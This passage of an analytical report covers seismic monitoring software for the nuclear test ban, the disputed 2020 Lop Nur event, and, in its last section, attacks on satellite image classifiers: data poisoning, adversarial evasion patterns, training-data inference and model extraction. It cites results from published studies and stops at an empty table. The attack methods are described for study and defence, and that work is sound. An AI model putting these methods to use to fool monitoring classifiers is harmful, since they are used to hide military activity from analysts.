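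The next step is to work out which detections came from the same event. One earthquake sends out several kinds of wave, which travel at different speeds and along different paths, so it can cause many detections at many stations. Unrelated detections can also look like a single event by chance. Arora, Russell and Sudderth's *NET-VISA* (2013) reports many thousands of detections a day, of which as many as 90% may be false. Global Association, a program from the 1990s, searches a grid of points covering the Earth for groups of detections that could have come from one place at one time.

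The centre issues a first automatic list of events after about an hour, and fuller lists after four and six hours as more data come in. Analysts then review the six-hour list by hand, correcting arrival times, deleting false events, separating events that the software has merged, and adding ones it missed. Their main product is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which includes only events detected by at least three primary stations. They keep weaker events in a longer list, which researchers often treat as correct when they test new software.

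The automatic lists badly need this review. Arora and colleagues found that Global Association missed nearly a third of the seismic events that mattered, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. A later paper, *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026), covered 587,407 events from ten years of one-hour lists, and analysts had rejected more than 58% of those events.

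A false event here is a reported event that never happened. Reporting one is very different from falsely accusing a state of a nuclear test, because nearly all real events are earthquakes, and separating those from explosions is a later task.

### NET-VISA: silence as evidence

Global Association builds events only from stations that detected something. An analyst also looks at the others. If a supposed earthquake lies near a sensitive station that recorded nothing, it probably did not happen. NET-VISA, a program that Arora's team began in 2009, puts this reasoning into a probability model. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections, using Bayes' rule:

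P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first factor on the right describes the usual pattern of events on Earth. The model assumes an average of 4.6 events an hour, with a tenth as many at each higher unit of magnitude, and most of them near the sites of earlier events. The second factor describes the stations. The program learns from past bulletins how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and distance, and how far its measurements tend to differ from the predictions of physics.

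Each candidate event gets a score, which compares the hypothesis that it happened with the hypothesis that its detections were noise. For one type of wave, the score is:

score = P(event) × [product of (1 − *p*) over the silent stations] × [product of *p* × *f* ÷ *n* over the detecting stations]

Here *p* is the chance that a station would detect the event, *f* is how probable the station's measurements are if the event caused them, and *n* is how probable they are if they were noise. A station that had a 90% chance of detecting the event but did not therefore cuts the score to a tenth. The program proposes events, shifts their positions at random, reassigns detections between them, and deletes any event whose score falls below 1.

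For the main test, Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of data and ran it on seven other days, in which analysts had confirmed 832 events. Global Association found 69.7% of them and NET-VISA found 88.5%, so Global Association missed about 250 events and NET-VISA fewer than 100. NET-VISA did this without adding false events. It improved most where evidence was scarce. Among the 36 events between magnitudes 2 and 3, the share found rose from 50% to 89%. NET-VISA did slightly worse on very deep earthquakes, but there were few of those, and an event 500 kilometres underground cannot be a nuclear test.

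Scoring against the analysts' list probably understates NET-VISA's gain, because the analysts started from Global Association's output and miss events too. The team also checked both lists against an American earthquake catalogue that draws on many more stations. Of the catalogue's 132 events in the continental United States, the analysts' list contained 3% and NET-VISA's contained 14%.

The model assigns a higher probability to events near earlier ones, which is a problem for a test-ban monitor because a cheating state may well choose a place without earthquakes. The designers gave 99.9% of the weight to the historical pattern and spread the other 0.1% evenly over the globe. Staff in Vienna later checked how this affected the score for North Korea's 2013 test. The explosion scored about 822 on a logarithmic scale where zero is the threshold for deletion, and its location lowered the score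 by only 13.

That result is less informative about small explosions. Arora and colleagues describe a weak event north of New Zealand that only three stations detected. It scored between 13 and 16, depending on the exact position, with location penalties of 10 or 11. At a position further from past earthquakes, the penalty was 17 and the score fell below zero, although a poorly matching detection also lowered the score. A small test, or a larger one muffled by a cavity, would leave similarly little evidence, so the penalty could decide whether the event appeared on the list.

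### Matching new signals to old ones

Reducing a recording to a few detections throws away most of its detail. That detail is useful because the rock between a source and a station hardly changes from year to year, so two events in the same place produce nearly the same waveforms at that station. Moore and Russell show that one station's recordings of five events at the North Korean test site match closely.

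*Waveform cross-correlation* uses this by sliding the recording of a past event, the template, along new data. At each position it computes a coefficient from the template's readings *x* and the new readings *y*:

*CC* = Σ*xy* ÷ √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²)

A value of 1 means the two signals have the same shape, whatever their size, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. At stations with many linked sensors, even a value of 0.2 can stand out from noise, because signals from elsewhere reach the sensors with the wrong delays and cancel out. Seismologists have used the method to detect events up to one magnitude unit smaller than detection-based systems can. It can also locate an event from a single station, which makes it attractive for cases such as the small event near Lop Nur in June 2020.

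CTBTO staff tested the program on aftershocks of the great Sumatra earthquake of April 2012 (Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues, 2012, in *International Data Centre*). They picked 16 aftershocks as templates and compared them with 44 days of data from seven stations. The program made about a million detections and assembled them into 4,924 candidate events. It found nearly all of the roughly 1,200 aftershocks in the reviewed bulletin, and 2,763 candidates matched no event in it.

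Those 2,763 events were unconfirmed candidates, not known missed earthquakes, and analysts reviewed a random sample of about 10%. Bobrov and colleagues concluded that stricter settings would have removed most of the bogus events from the automatic list. In an earlier trial on a smaller Chinese earthquake, analysts reviewed 45 of 115 new candidates and confirmed 36. The more worrying discovery at Sumatra was that the bulletin had missed five events from the first 24 hours that all seven stations had recorded. The largest had a magnitude of 4.95, compared with the 4.1 the data centre measured for North Korea's first nuclear test. The team called such misses unacceptable in a system that monitors for nuclear tests, because a state could plan to exploit them. To do so, however, the state would have to wait for a great earthquake in a suitable place.

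A first explosion at a new site has no template to match. SIGVISA, which Moore and Russell built, is designed to address this by modelling the whole recording. For any supposed event, it predicts the signal at each station in two parts. One is a smooth outline of how the shaking rises and dies away, based on physics and general experience. The other is the fine detail, based on past events nearby. Without such events, the prediction falls back on the outline, and the system has to locate the event from arrival times, as NET-VISA does.

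The test covered two weeks in the western United States after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Nevada in February 2008. Moore and Russell trained SIGVISA on a year of regional data and the first six hours of aftershocks, and compared every list with a catalogue from much denser local networks:

| List | Share of catalogue events found | Share of listed events in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Global Association | 6.4% | 51% |
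| NET-VISA | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Vienna's analysts | 9% | nearly 100% |
| SIGVISA, matched to Global Association | 19.3% | 51% |
| SIGVISA, most sensitive setting | 33% | 14% |

All the shares in the middle column are low because the catalogue includes earthquakes far too small for a global network to detect. Tripling the number found at the same rate of false events is still a large gain, and some of the "false" events may have been real ones missing from the catalogue.

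However, the gain came mostly from places where earlier events had been recorded. To test SIGVISA elsewhere, Moore and Russell collected 24 events from three months that were more than 50 kilometres from any earlier event. At the matched setting, SIGVISA found six, the same number as Global Association. So the method should help most at known test sites and among aftershocks, but there is only slight evidence that it would help at a secret new site. SIGVISA also took 840 processor cores 48 hours to process the two weeks of data, nearly 200 times the computing that NET-VISA needed for two weeks of data from the whole world.

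### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists, not these programs, decide whether an event was an explosion, using physical differences between explosions and earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so the first movement at every station should be away from the source. In an earthquake, the first movement is away from the source at some stations and towards it at others. Explosions also produce weak surface waves for their size. A source many kilometres down is almost certainly natural.

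Small events often yield only some of these measurements, and an older American method needed the full set to classify an event. Koermer, Carmichael and Williams (2025), in *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring*, describe a replacement from Los Alamos National Laboratory that can learn from incomplete records and gives a probability for each category. In tests on simulated and real data, it was more accurate overall than the older method and missed fewer explosions.

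Their method also separates the probability from the decision. The user states how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the program picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. If *p* is the probability of an explosion, and correct answers cost nothing, the rule is to declare one when:

*p* × (cost of a missed explosion) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false accusation)

A government that considers a false accusation and a missed test equally bad will accuse another state when the probability that an event was a nuclear test exceeds 50%. A government that considers a missed test ten times worse will do so above about 9%. If the probability were 20%, the two would reach opposite verdicts from the same data and software, and neither would have made a technical error. The treaty allows this because it lets each state judge events for itself.

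Newer deep-learning programs learn the differences directly from recordings. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) sorted recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as avalanches, and noise in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*. Their best neural networks, which process each signal as an image of its frequencies over time, were right more than 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the best classifier using features chosen by people. One of these networks scans a day of a station's data in nine seconds.

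Analysts in Vienna would benefit from the speed, but the accuracy does not easily carry over to their global data. The explosions were mostly quarry blasts recorded at short range by local stations. Each of the four categories also made up a quarter of the test set, whereas nearly all events in the global data are earthquakes. In 2013, when there was one nuclear test, analysts confirmed about 43,000 events. A classifier that was wrong about 8% of them would have made more than 3,000 mistakes.

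### What runs in Vienna in 2026

NET-VISA is the learned method established in daily operations. Since January 2018, all the analysts have used it for a second look after finishing with Global Association's list. Between July 2018 and July 2019, its list contained 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association. Just over half of the events on each list were absent from the bulletin, so NET-VISA improved on Global Association mainly by missing fewer events. When tuning it, staff had treated a missed event as ten times worse than a false one.

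Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested a newer version of NET-VISA in a full copy of the pipeline and had an analyst judge the results. In 2025 the signatories' technical working group approved replacing Global Association's list with NET-VISA's as the analysts' starting point. According to the CTBTO, the approved version uses long-term statistics, whereas the earlier one re-estimated many of its numbers every week. That should make the approved version easier to check, because test results from one month would still apply the next.

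Template matching has a smaller role. The centre is preparing software that compares new events with past ones for expert technical analysis, a service the treaty provides for. SIGVISA remains a research system. In September 2025, participants in a CTBTO conference session, *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025), were still discussing how to build deep-learning methods into the organisation's software.

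### Signing the data

Local staff usually operate a station, so a state under suspicion may be running the sensor that could expose it. To guard against tampering, the station's equipment computes a digital signature for each block of data using a private key, a secret number kept in protected hardware at the station. Anyone can then use a linked number, the public key, to check that the block came from that station and has not been changed since it was signed.

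It would be simpler for the station and the data centre to share one secret key, but anyone who can check a signature with that key can also forge one. An accused state could then say that its accusers had invented the evidence. Public-key signatures avoid this problem and leave the data readable, so the host can see what is being sent. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on the forgery problem when American and Soviet negotiators were discussing sensors on each other's territory. He also found that a signature can conceal a short message, which gives the host a reason to inspect the signing equipment.

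A signature would not expose someone who broke into the vault and replaced the sensor's output with an artificial signal. Stations therefore have switches that register when someone opens an enclosure, and the signed data include the switches' readings. The rest of the network provides another check, because a forged recording has to agree with how stations in other countries recorded the same waves. A suspicious silence at one sensitive station would also stand out in the way that NET-VISA measures.

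The host country can also stop sending data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea released radiation, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting for days. A Russian official replied that sending the data was voluntary, which is true until the treaty enters into force. Cryptography could not recover the missing measurements, but every signatory could see that they were missing.

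### Running a rival program on the same data

A government that distrusts the test-ban monitoring software in Vienna can run its own software on the raw recordings. This largely avoids a problem that inspectors face when they use a detector on a warhead, where they have to establish that nobody has altered the detector's program. If the two programs give different results for an event, both sides can look for the reason in the same signed data.

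Israel's national data centre has helped to build such a program. Cohen and colleagues, two of whom work there, wanted to remove false events from the one-hour list while giving reasons an analyst could follow. Their classifier scores how well an event fits the physics, with separate scores for the stations that detected it and the stations that should have. They tested it on a year of data with 61,658 events, at a setting that kept 95% of the real ones. A simple version rejected 30% of the false events without the fit scores and 59% with them. A more complex, less transparent program that also used the scores rejected 72%.

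The 59% version kept 95% of real events, but if the test year had the same mix of events as the whole decade, it would have lost about 1,300 real events while removing about 21,000 false ones. Cohen and colleagues propose it as a screening tool to reduce the analysts' workload. A state looking for one hidden explosion would also want someone to check the rejected events.

A second program is also not a fully independent check. Both the Israeli classifier and NET-VISA were trained on lists that Vienna's analysts had reviewed, so they may make the same mistakes, as missile detectors trained on the same intelligence estimate might. Catalogues from local networks include events that the analysts never saw, so researchers can use them to measure how often both programs are wrong about the same event.

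Not every signatory can do this work. Since 2022 a CTBTO programme has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres and has given equipment to 19, along with free software for analysing the data. People outside governments have less access. At the end of 2025, 60 researchers in 13 countries had contracts for free access to specific data, so a journalist or independent expert who wants to check an accusation may still have to rely on recordings from public earthquake networks.

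## The dispute over a small seismic event near Lop Nur in June 2020

China tested nuclear weapons at Lop Nur, in its western desert, until 1996. On June 22, 2020, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a very weak signal from that region. More than five years later, the United States said the signal came from a secret nuclear test, and China denied it. The station belongs to the test-ban network, so both governments can examine the same recording. They still disagree, partly because the signal is so faint and partly because the United States seems to have other, unpublished evidence.

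### The accusation and the replies

On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and had been preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tons. He said that the Chinese military had hidden its tests by *decoupling*, which means setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity to muffle its seismic signal. He gave no time of day, place or magnitude.

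According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), American reports had voiced "concerns" about Lop Nur since 2019, but this was the first time the United States directly accused China of breaking its test-ban obligations. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on February 11 and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others.

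Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, had already replied on the day of the speech that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Rodgers and Bermudez quote his statement in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a Washington think tank that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had measured a magnitude 2.75 event. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". Charter97 (2026) identified the station as PS23. Floyd issued a second statement the same day. According to CTBTO, the network had recorded two very small events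 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC. The network can identify a likely nuclear test if its yield is about 500 tons or more. Both events were far smaller, so these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the events only in the second statement, and suspects some contact between his organisation and Washington. The two statements are compatible, though, because the first was about events that looked like a nuclear test. The centre's reviewed bulletin also leaves out anything that fewer than three primary stations detected, and only one station is known to have recorded this signal clearly, so a search of the bulletin for June 22 would have found nothing at 09:18. But the first statement left many readers thinking that the network had recorded nothing, which made the second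 look like a retreat.

### One ratio from one station

An underground event sends out compressional waves, or P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. Slower shear waves, or S waves, follow and move the rock from side to side. An explosion's even outward push produces strong P waves and weak S waves. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger S waves. Seismologists therefore compare the two:

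P/S ratio = size of the P wave ÷ size of the S wave

A high ratio points to an explosion rather than an earthquake, and the two are easy to tell apart in a clear recording. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, the geologist Dengler (2026) recalls that most students in an introductory course could pick out the explosion when given one recording of each on the final exam.

The ratio of P-wave to S-wave size is much harder to measure when the recording is barely above the background noise. Suppose the P wave has a size of 4 and the S wave a size of 2, in units where the noise is about 1. The true ratio is 2, but noise could push the measured ratio up to 5 (5 ÷ 1) or down to 1 (3 ÷ 3). Most of this error comes from the S wave, because the ratio divides by its size, and a small change in a small divisor changes the result a lot.

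A second station would also help because an earthquake sends strong P waves in some directions and strong S waves in others, depending on the fault's orientation. If the only station lies where the P waves are strong and the S waves weak, the earthquake will look like an explosion in its recording. Stations on several sides would reveal the difference, since an explosion should look much the same from every direction.

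Experience with past tests is of limited use here. Dengler lists ten documented Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Each unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the weakest test shook the ground more than 100 times as hard as the 2020 event.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, published its analysis of the signal on February 19. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which can fit an explosion. Liang quotes NORSAR's caution that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when the evidence is limited to one good station. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the event might still have been natural.

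The location is just as uncertain. With a single station of many linked sensors, analysts can estimate the direction of a source from the order in which the wave reaches the sensors, and its distance from the delay between the P and S waves. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction shifts the estimated location by about 60 kilometres. Yeaw placed the explosion at the test grounds, but the positions the CTBTO published are more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

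Even a perfect measurement of the ratio would show only that something exploded. Yeaw ruled out mining as well as an earthquake, probably because the event was "singular". Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, which spreads out the signal. But a single large chemical explosion, which the treaty allows, would also look singular. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive gas or dust from a nuclear explosion.

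### From three tons to a thousand

NORSAR put the yield at 3 to 15 tons, according to Osugi. Ford (2026) reports in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* that Yeaw estimated about 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 for a conventional one. Dando told NPR it was perhaps tens of tons. These estimates are reasonably close for such a small event, but Yeaw's assumes that the explosion was in close contact with hard rock, and the United States alleges that it was not.

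When an explosive is packed tightly into rock, the shock goes straight into the rock. In a large cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses the gas around the explosive, and the walls receive a much gentler push. This made the American Sterling test, in a Mississippi salt dome, look about 70 times smaller than it was. In hard rock, the expected reduction was only 20 to 40 times, according to a 2012 report by the US national academies that Liang summarises. The seismologist Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, where the reduction was about 5 to 10 times.

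Multiplying the apparent yield by each factor gives the range of possible true yields, in tons:

| Apparent yield | Tunnel-like cavity (5–10) | Hard rock (20–40) | Salt, best recorded case (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 10 | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 15 | 75–150 | 300–600 | 1,050 |

So one faint signal is compatible with a yield of anywhere from 3 tons to about 1,000 tons. Dando gives a similar upper limit. Specialists also disagree about which column applies. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, whereas Liang points out that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other hard rock. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, stresses in his podcast with Stein, *Conscious Decoupling*, that there are very few data on decoupling and that how much it muffles the waves depends on their frequency.

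Decoupling can also fail to hide a test. Lewis argues that a small event near a known cavity would still attract attention, and that satellite images can often show the digging. Kitov adds that radioactive gas can escape through cracks even when seismometers detect nothing.

### Searching three days of recordings

Kitov wanted to know whether the network had recorded a test that its routine processing had missed. The news reports he had gave the date but not the time or time zone, so he reprocessed all the data from June 21 to June 23. He searched an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometres that includes Lop Nur, using template matching with 76 past events from the reviewed bulletin.

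The program produced 30 candidate events: 12 on June 21, 12 on June 22 and 6 on June 23. The bulletin listed only one event in the area over those days. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred at 10:38 UTC on June 22, 80 minutes after the disputed signal. Kitov considers it too strong for anyone to mistake for the alleged test. It is almost certainly the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez found in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, since the times agree to the minute.

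Twenty of the 30 candidates occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. Earthquakes don't follow the time of day, so Kitov takes this as a hint that most of the candidates came from open-pit mines and other industry. The candidates were also mainly in places where the network had often recorded events before.

The timing is weaker evidence of mine blasting than it first appears. Kitov gives the time of the bulletin event in UTC, and if the other times are also in UTC, the busy hours ran from about noon to 9 p.m. local solar time at Lop Nur. In that case, the quietest hours, with a single candidate, fell in the local morning, when a mine would normally be operating. Many mines blast in the afternoon, so the explanation may still be right, but blasting records from the mines would be much better evidence. Also, no analyst had reviewed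 the candidates.

Kitov's search is most useful for showing how common small events are in this region. It found a dozen candidates on June 22 alone, so finding a small event on the date the Americans named is not remarkable in itself. The search is much less useful for assessing the event at 09:18, because Kitov maps the candidates without listing all their times, and readers cannot tell whether one of them matches it.

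Failing to find a match would also be weak evidence against an explosion. At the distance of the nearer stations, a template can detect only events within several kilometres of the event it was made from. Even if each template reached 10 kilometres, which is generous, 76 of them would cover about 4% of the area. The program also rejects a candidate unless enough reliable stations contributed to it, so a signal that only PS23 recorded might well be rejected. The bulletin events Kitov used date from 2003 onwards, so they include none of China's acknowledged nuclear tests. Liang cites two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who wrote in 2020 that templates from known test sites might reveal new explosions there down to a few tons or less. A search using recordings of the old Lop Nur tests would be a better check on the American claim, at least if any explosion was where the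 Americans place it.

### The case for a test

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, is the most confident of the later analyses by outsiders. An explosion in a cavity may cause the cavity to collapse shortly afterwards, which would produce a second signal. SWP argues that this fits the 12-second gap between the two signals, and that the pattern matches neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. It places the source beneath the test site.

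The published positions do not fit well with an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. The collapse should occur where the explosion did, but the coordinates in Floyd's statement place the two events about 59 kilometres apart. The signals were so faint that the positions may be wrong by that much. In that case, the data are also too poor to place the source beneath the test site, unless SWP relies on recordings from the national stations it mentions. NORSAR, which examined the signal, did not rule out an earthquake.

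SWP also argues that the yield suggests a nuclear explosion. It multiplies 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, far more than permitted experiments release. This reasoning is partly circular, because the larger yield follows only if the explosion was decoupled, and the main reason for thinking it was is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the yield is about 10 tons, which a moderate-sized chemical charge could produce. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive.

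Satellite images have not helped much to settle the dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and found no significant change. A test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the tunnels without leaving a trace on the surface. Other images show that China built roads, tunnels and storage for explosives at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024, but SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

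Ford, a former US official who once held DiNanno's post, finds the American claims "highly credible" because, he argues, they cannot rest on the seismic signal alone. DiNanno spoke of tests in the plural and of preparations for "designated" yields, and a seismometer cannot show what yield was planned. Lewis, who is more sceptical about the size of any test, also infers from the wording that someone told the Americans or that they intercepted a message. The State Department's June 2020 compliance report, which Ford helped to prepare, also referred to a classified annex. Officials drafted the report before June 22, so it cannot be evidence about that day, but it shows that American suspicions predated the signal.

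### What each side knew

China knows what happened at Lop Nur and could publish its own seismic recordings or records of mining and construction, but it has offered only a denial. Withholding these records is weak evidence of a test, because an innocent state might also refuse to open a nuclear site to its rival. The State Department's 2020 report says that China had frequently blocked data from its own stations in the test-ban network. A clear recording from inside China would have been especially valuable because it could have provided the second direction that PS23 lacked.

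The United States has the PS23 recording, a classified seismic network and whatever its intelligence agencies collected. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any evidence beyond the public seismic data. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the 2020 test, but the government has published a conclusion and a few numbers without the intelligence that might support them. Protecting a source is a good reason to withhold that intelligence, but other governments must then decide how far to trust Washington, which was considering new tests of its own when it made the accusation.

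These differences can lead honest analysts to opposite conclusions from the same recording. As a hypothetical example, suppose a signal like this is five times as likely if there was a secret test as if there was not. A seismologist who initially put the chance of a test at 1% would raise it to about 5%. An official whose intelligence had already suggested even odds would raise it to about 83%. Better seismic analysis might not end the dispute, because most of their disagreement comes from information that only the official has.

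Machine learning has played no known part in the accusation. Dengler guesses that better algorithms are one reason the event resurfaced after so long, but Yeaw said only that he had looked at additional data. Any classifier would have had to rely on the same single noisy recording, with no confirmed decoupled Chinese tests to train on.

### An inspection nobody can request

Under the treaty, Osugi writes, the United States could first have asked China to explain the event, directly or through the CTBTO. If that failed, it could have requested an on-site inspection, in which an international team could search around the epicentre for new tunnels, signs of collapse and radioactive gas seeping from the ground. The gas would be the strongest evidence of a nuclear explosion.

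None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine states: the United States, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Ratification by the United States and China, the two parties to this dispute, would therefore not be enough.

Even if the treaty had been in force, inspectors would have had to know where to look. Its protocol limits an inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The two published positions are further apart than that, and the test site is further away still. The state requesting the inspection would have to choose which area to search, perhaps using satellite pictures or other intelligence, which the treaty allows. Finding nothing in the wrong place would not clear China. The most useful radioactive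 gases also decay within weeks or months. An inspection in 2020 could have looked for them, but one in late 2026 would need to find longer-lived traces, probably by drilling.

There is also some dispute over what counts as a violation, since the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States holds that any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, breaks the ban. This dispute would hardly matter for an explosion of 10 tons. According to SWP, the permitted American experiments release nuclear energy equal to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

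States could agree on visits before the test-ban treaty takes effect, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers to Nevada from the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that China and Russia declined. The test-ban treaty's voluntary notices of large chemical explosions would not have covered this case, because they apply only to explosions of 300 tons or more.

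### A tunnel in Nevada

On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to study decoupling. The test was meant to improve detection of the kind of explosion that Washington had accused China of hiding, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The team added radioactive tracers, and the data will be used to check scientific models and refine detection algorithms.

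This addresses the gap Lewis complained about, that hardly any measurements of decoupled explosions exist. But it cannot show what happened in 2020, because Nevada's rock differs from Lop Nur's, and recordings made near a known explosion are very different from one faint signal recorded 720 kilometres away.

The experiment also puts the United States in the position of the state under suspicion. Months earlier, Lewis had discussed plans for such explosions in the same tunnel and remarked that they would probably look like hidden testing to Russia or China. The United States announced its experiment and said that the explosives were chemical, but a foreign seismologist would have to take the claim about the explosives on trust.

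### The arrest of Youlin Chen

Chinese security officers arrested Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who studies North Korea's nuclear tests, at Beijing's airport on November 5, 2024. He had been visiting family and lecturing at two universities. Samson (2026), in *Boston seismologist’s family breaks silence after 2 years of secret detention*, reports that China charged him with espionage on May 1, 2025. The case became public in July 2026, while he was awaiting trial.

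Chen's wife, Yufang Rong, says that officials have questioned him more than 100 times about the seismic signals of North Korean tests. Eric Lebson, a former US security official who advises the family, believes that China wants Chen's knowledge in order to hide its own tests by decoupling, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). Lebson says that experts his organisation consulted share the concern. However, Lebson is working for Chen's release and infers China's motive from the questioning. No public evidence connects the arrest with the 2020 event, and the arrest cannot have been a response to DiNanno's speech, which came 15 months later.

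Other parts of the account have firmer support. The State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the research, and a December 2020 paper is marked on its cover as approved for public release. Lebson says that Chen worked with Chinese academics, used publicly available Chinese data and never held a security clearance. The State Department has designated Chen as wrongfully detained. The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026) reports that China rejects that description and says it is handling the case under its laws. China has not published its evidence.

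Chen's arrest gives other seismologists a reason to avoid Chinese data and Chinese colleagues, whatever his interrogators wanted. Human-rights groups say that China's secrecy law lets officials classify data that is already public, so scientists cannot be sure that an open recording will remain safe to use. If another faint signal came from Lop Nur, independent analysts would most need recordings from stations inside China.

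## Satellite image classifiers and attempts to deceive them

Rodgers and Bermudez looked for signs of a nuclear test at Lop Nur by comparing satellite pictures of one tunnel area from two dates. This method is practical for a known site. But a state looking for a rival's mobile missile launchers has to search far more pictures than its analysts can view, so it needs software to choose which ones they look at.

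The simplest image classifiers give a whole satellite picture one label, such as "crop field" or "hospital". Detectors draw boxes around objects such as ships, cars and aircraft, and segmentation programs mark which pixels belong to a vehicle. Analysts can also find changes, such as a new building, by running the same program on pictures of one place from different dates. Analysts start with what the software flags and may never see the rest, so a rival who makes the classifier miss something may also hide it from them.

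### Four threats and the access each one needs

Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, lists four threats to software that analyses satellite images: data poisoning, model evasion, data inference and model extraction. These threats require very different access. She returned to the subject in May 2026 in *The emerging AI battlespace*.

*Data poisoning* usually requires access to the training files or their labels. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, simulated a version that works without that access. An attacker lays out a pattern on open ground, satellites photograph it, and the pictures end up in the training set of a building classifier. The classifier should then associate the pattern with empty land and miss buildings marked with it. The attack was weak. Lanier and colleagues cite much stronger attacks on other kinds of images,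 with success rates from 79% to nearly 100%, but those required full control of the training data.

*Model evasion* means giving the finished classifier an adversarial input. The attacker must be able to alter either the image file or the scene in front of the camera, and it helps to know the model. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, measured how much it helps. Their classifier was right about 73% of a standard set of small everyday pictures. They then altered the pictures using different amounts of knowledge about it:

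| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret saved only ten percentage points. However, the attackers could change any pixel in the file, which someone painting a roof can't do. RAND also warns that the figures would differ for other models.

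*Data inference* means working out what data a model was trained on. Lanier and colleagues used building classifiers, each trained on Rio de Janeiro, Las Vegas or Shanghai. By running pictures of each city through the models, they could tell which city each model was trained on, because a model makes smaller errors on the kind of data it learned from. A rival might use this to find out which regions a state has been studying, but the researchers had full access to the models and only three cities to choose from. As a defence, they tested training on outlines instead of full-colour pictures. This removed much of the local character and, they report, also made the classifier more accurate.

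*Model extraction* means copying a model by sending it many images and training a new model on its outputs. The attacker must be able to submit images and see the results, which a company selling image analysis may allow but a military classifier on a closed network does not. A good copy would also help with evasion, since the attacker could test patterns on it in private.

### A place that the satellite photographs again

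A satellite returns to the same place every few days, under different light and from a different angle. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), a study led by Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues tested whether one pattern could deceive a classifier despite these changes. They chose 66 places with at least eight usable pictures each, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Using full knowledge of the model, they designed a square pattern to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, and digitally inserted it into every picture.

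| Width of the pattern | Designed from one picture: chosen label / any wrong label | Designed from four pictures: chosen label / any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
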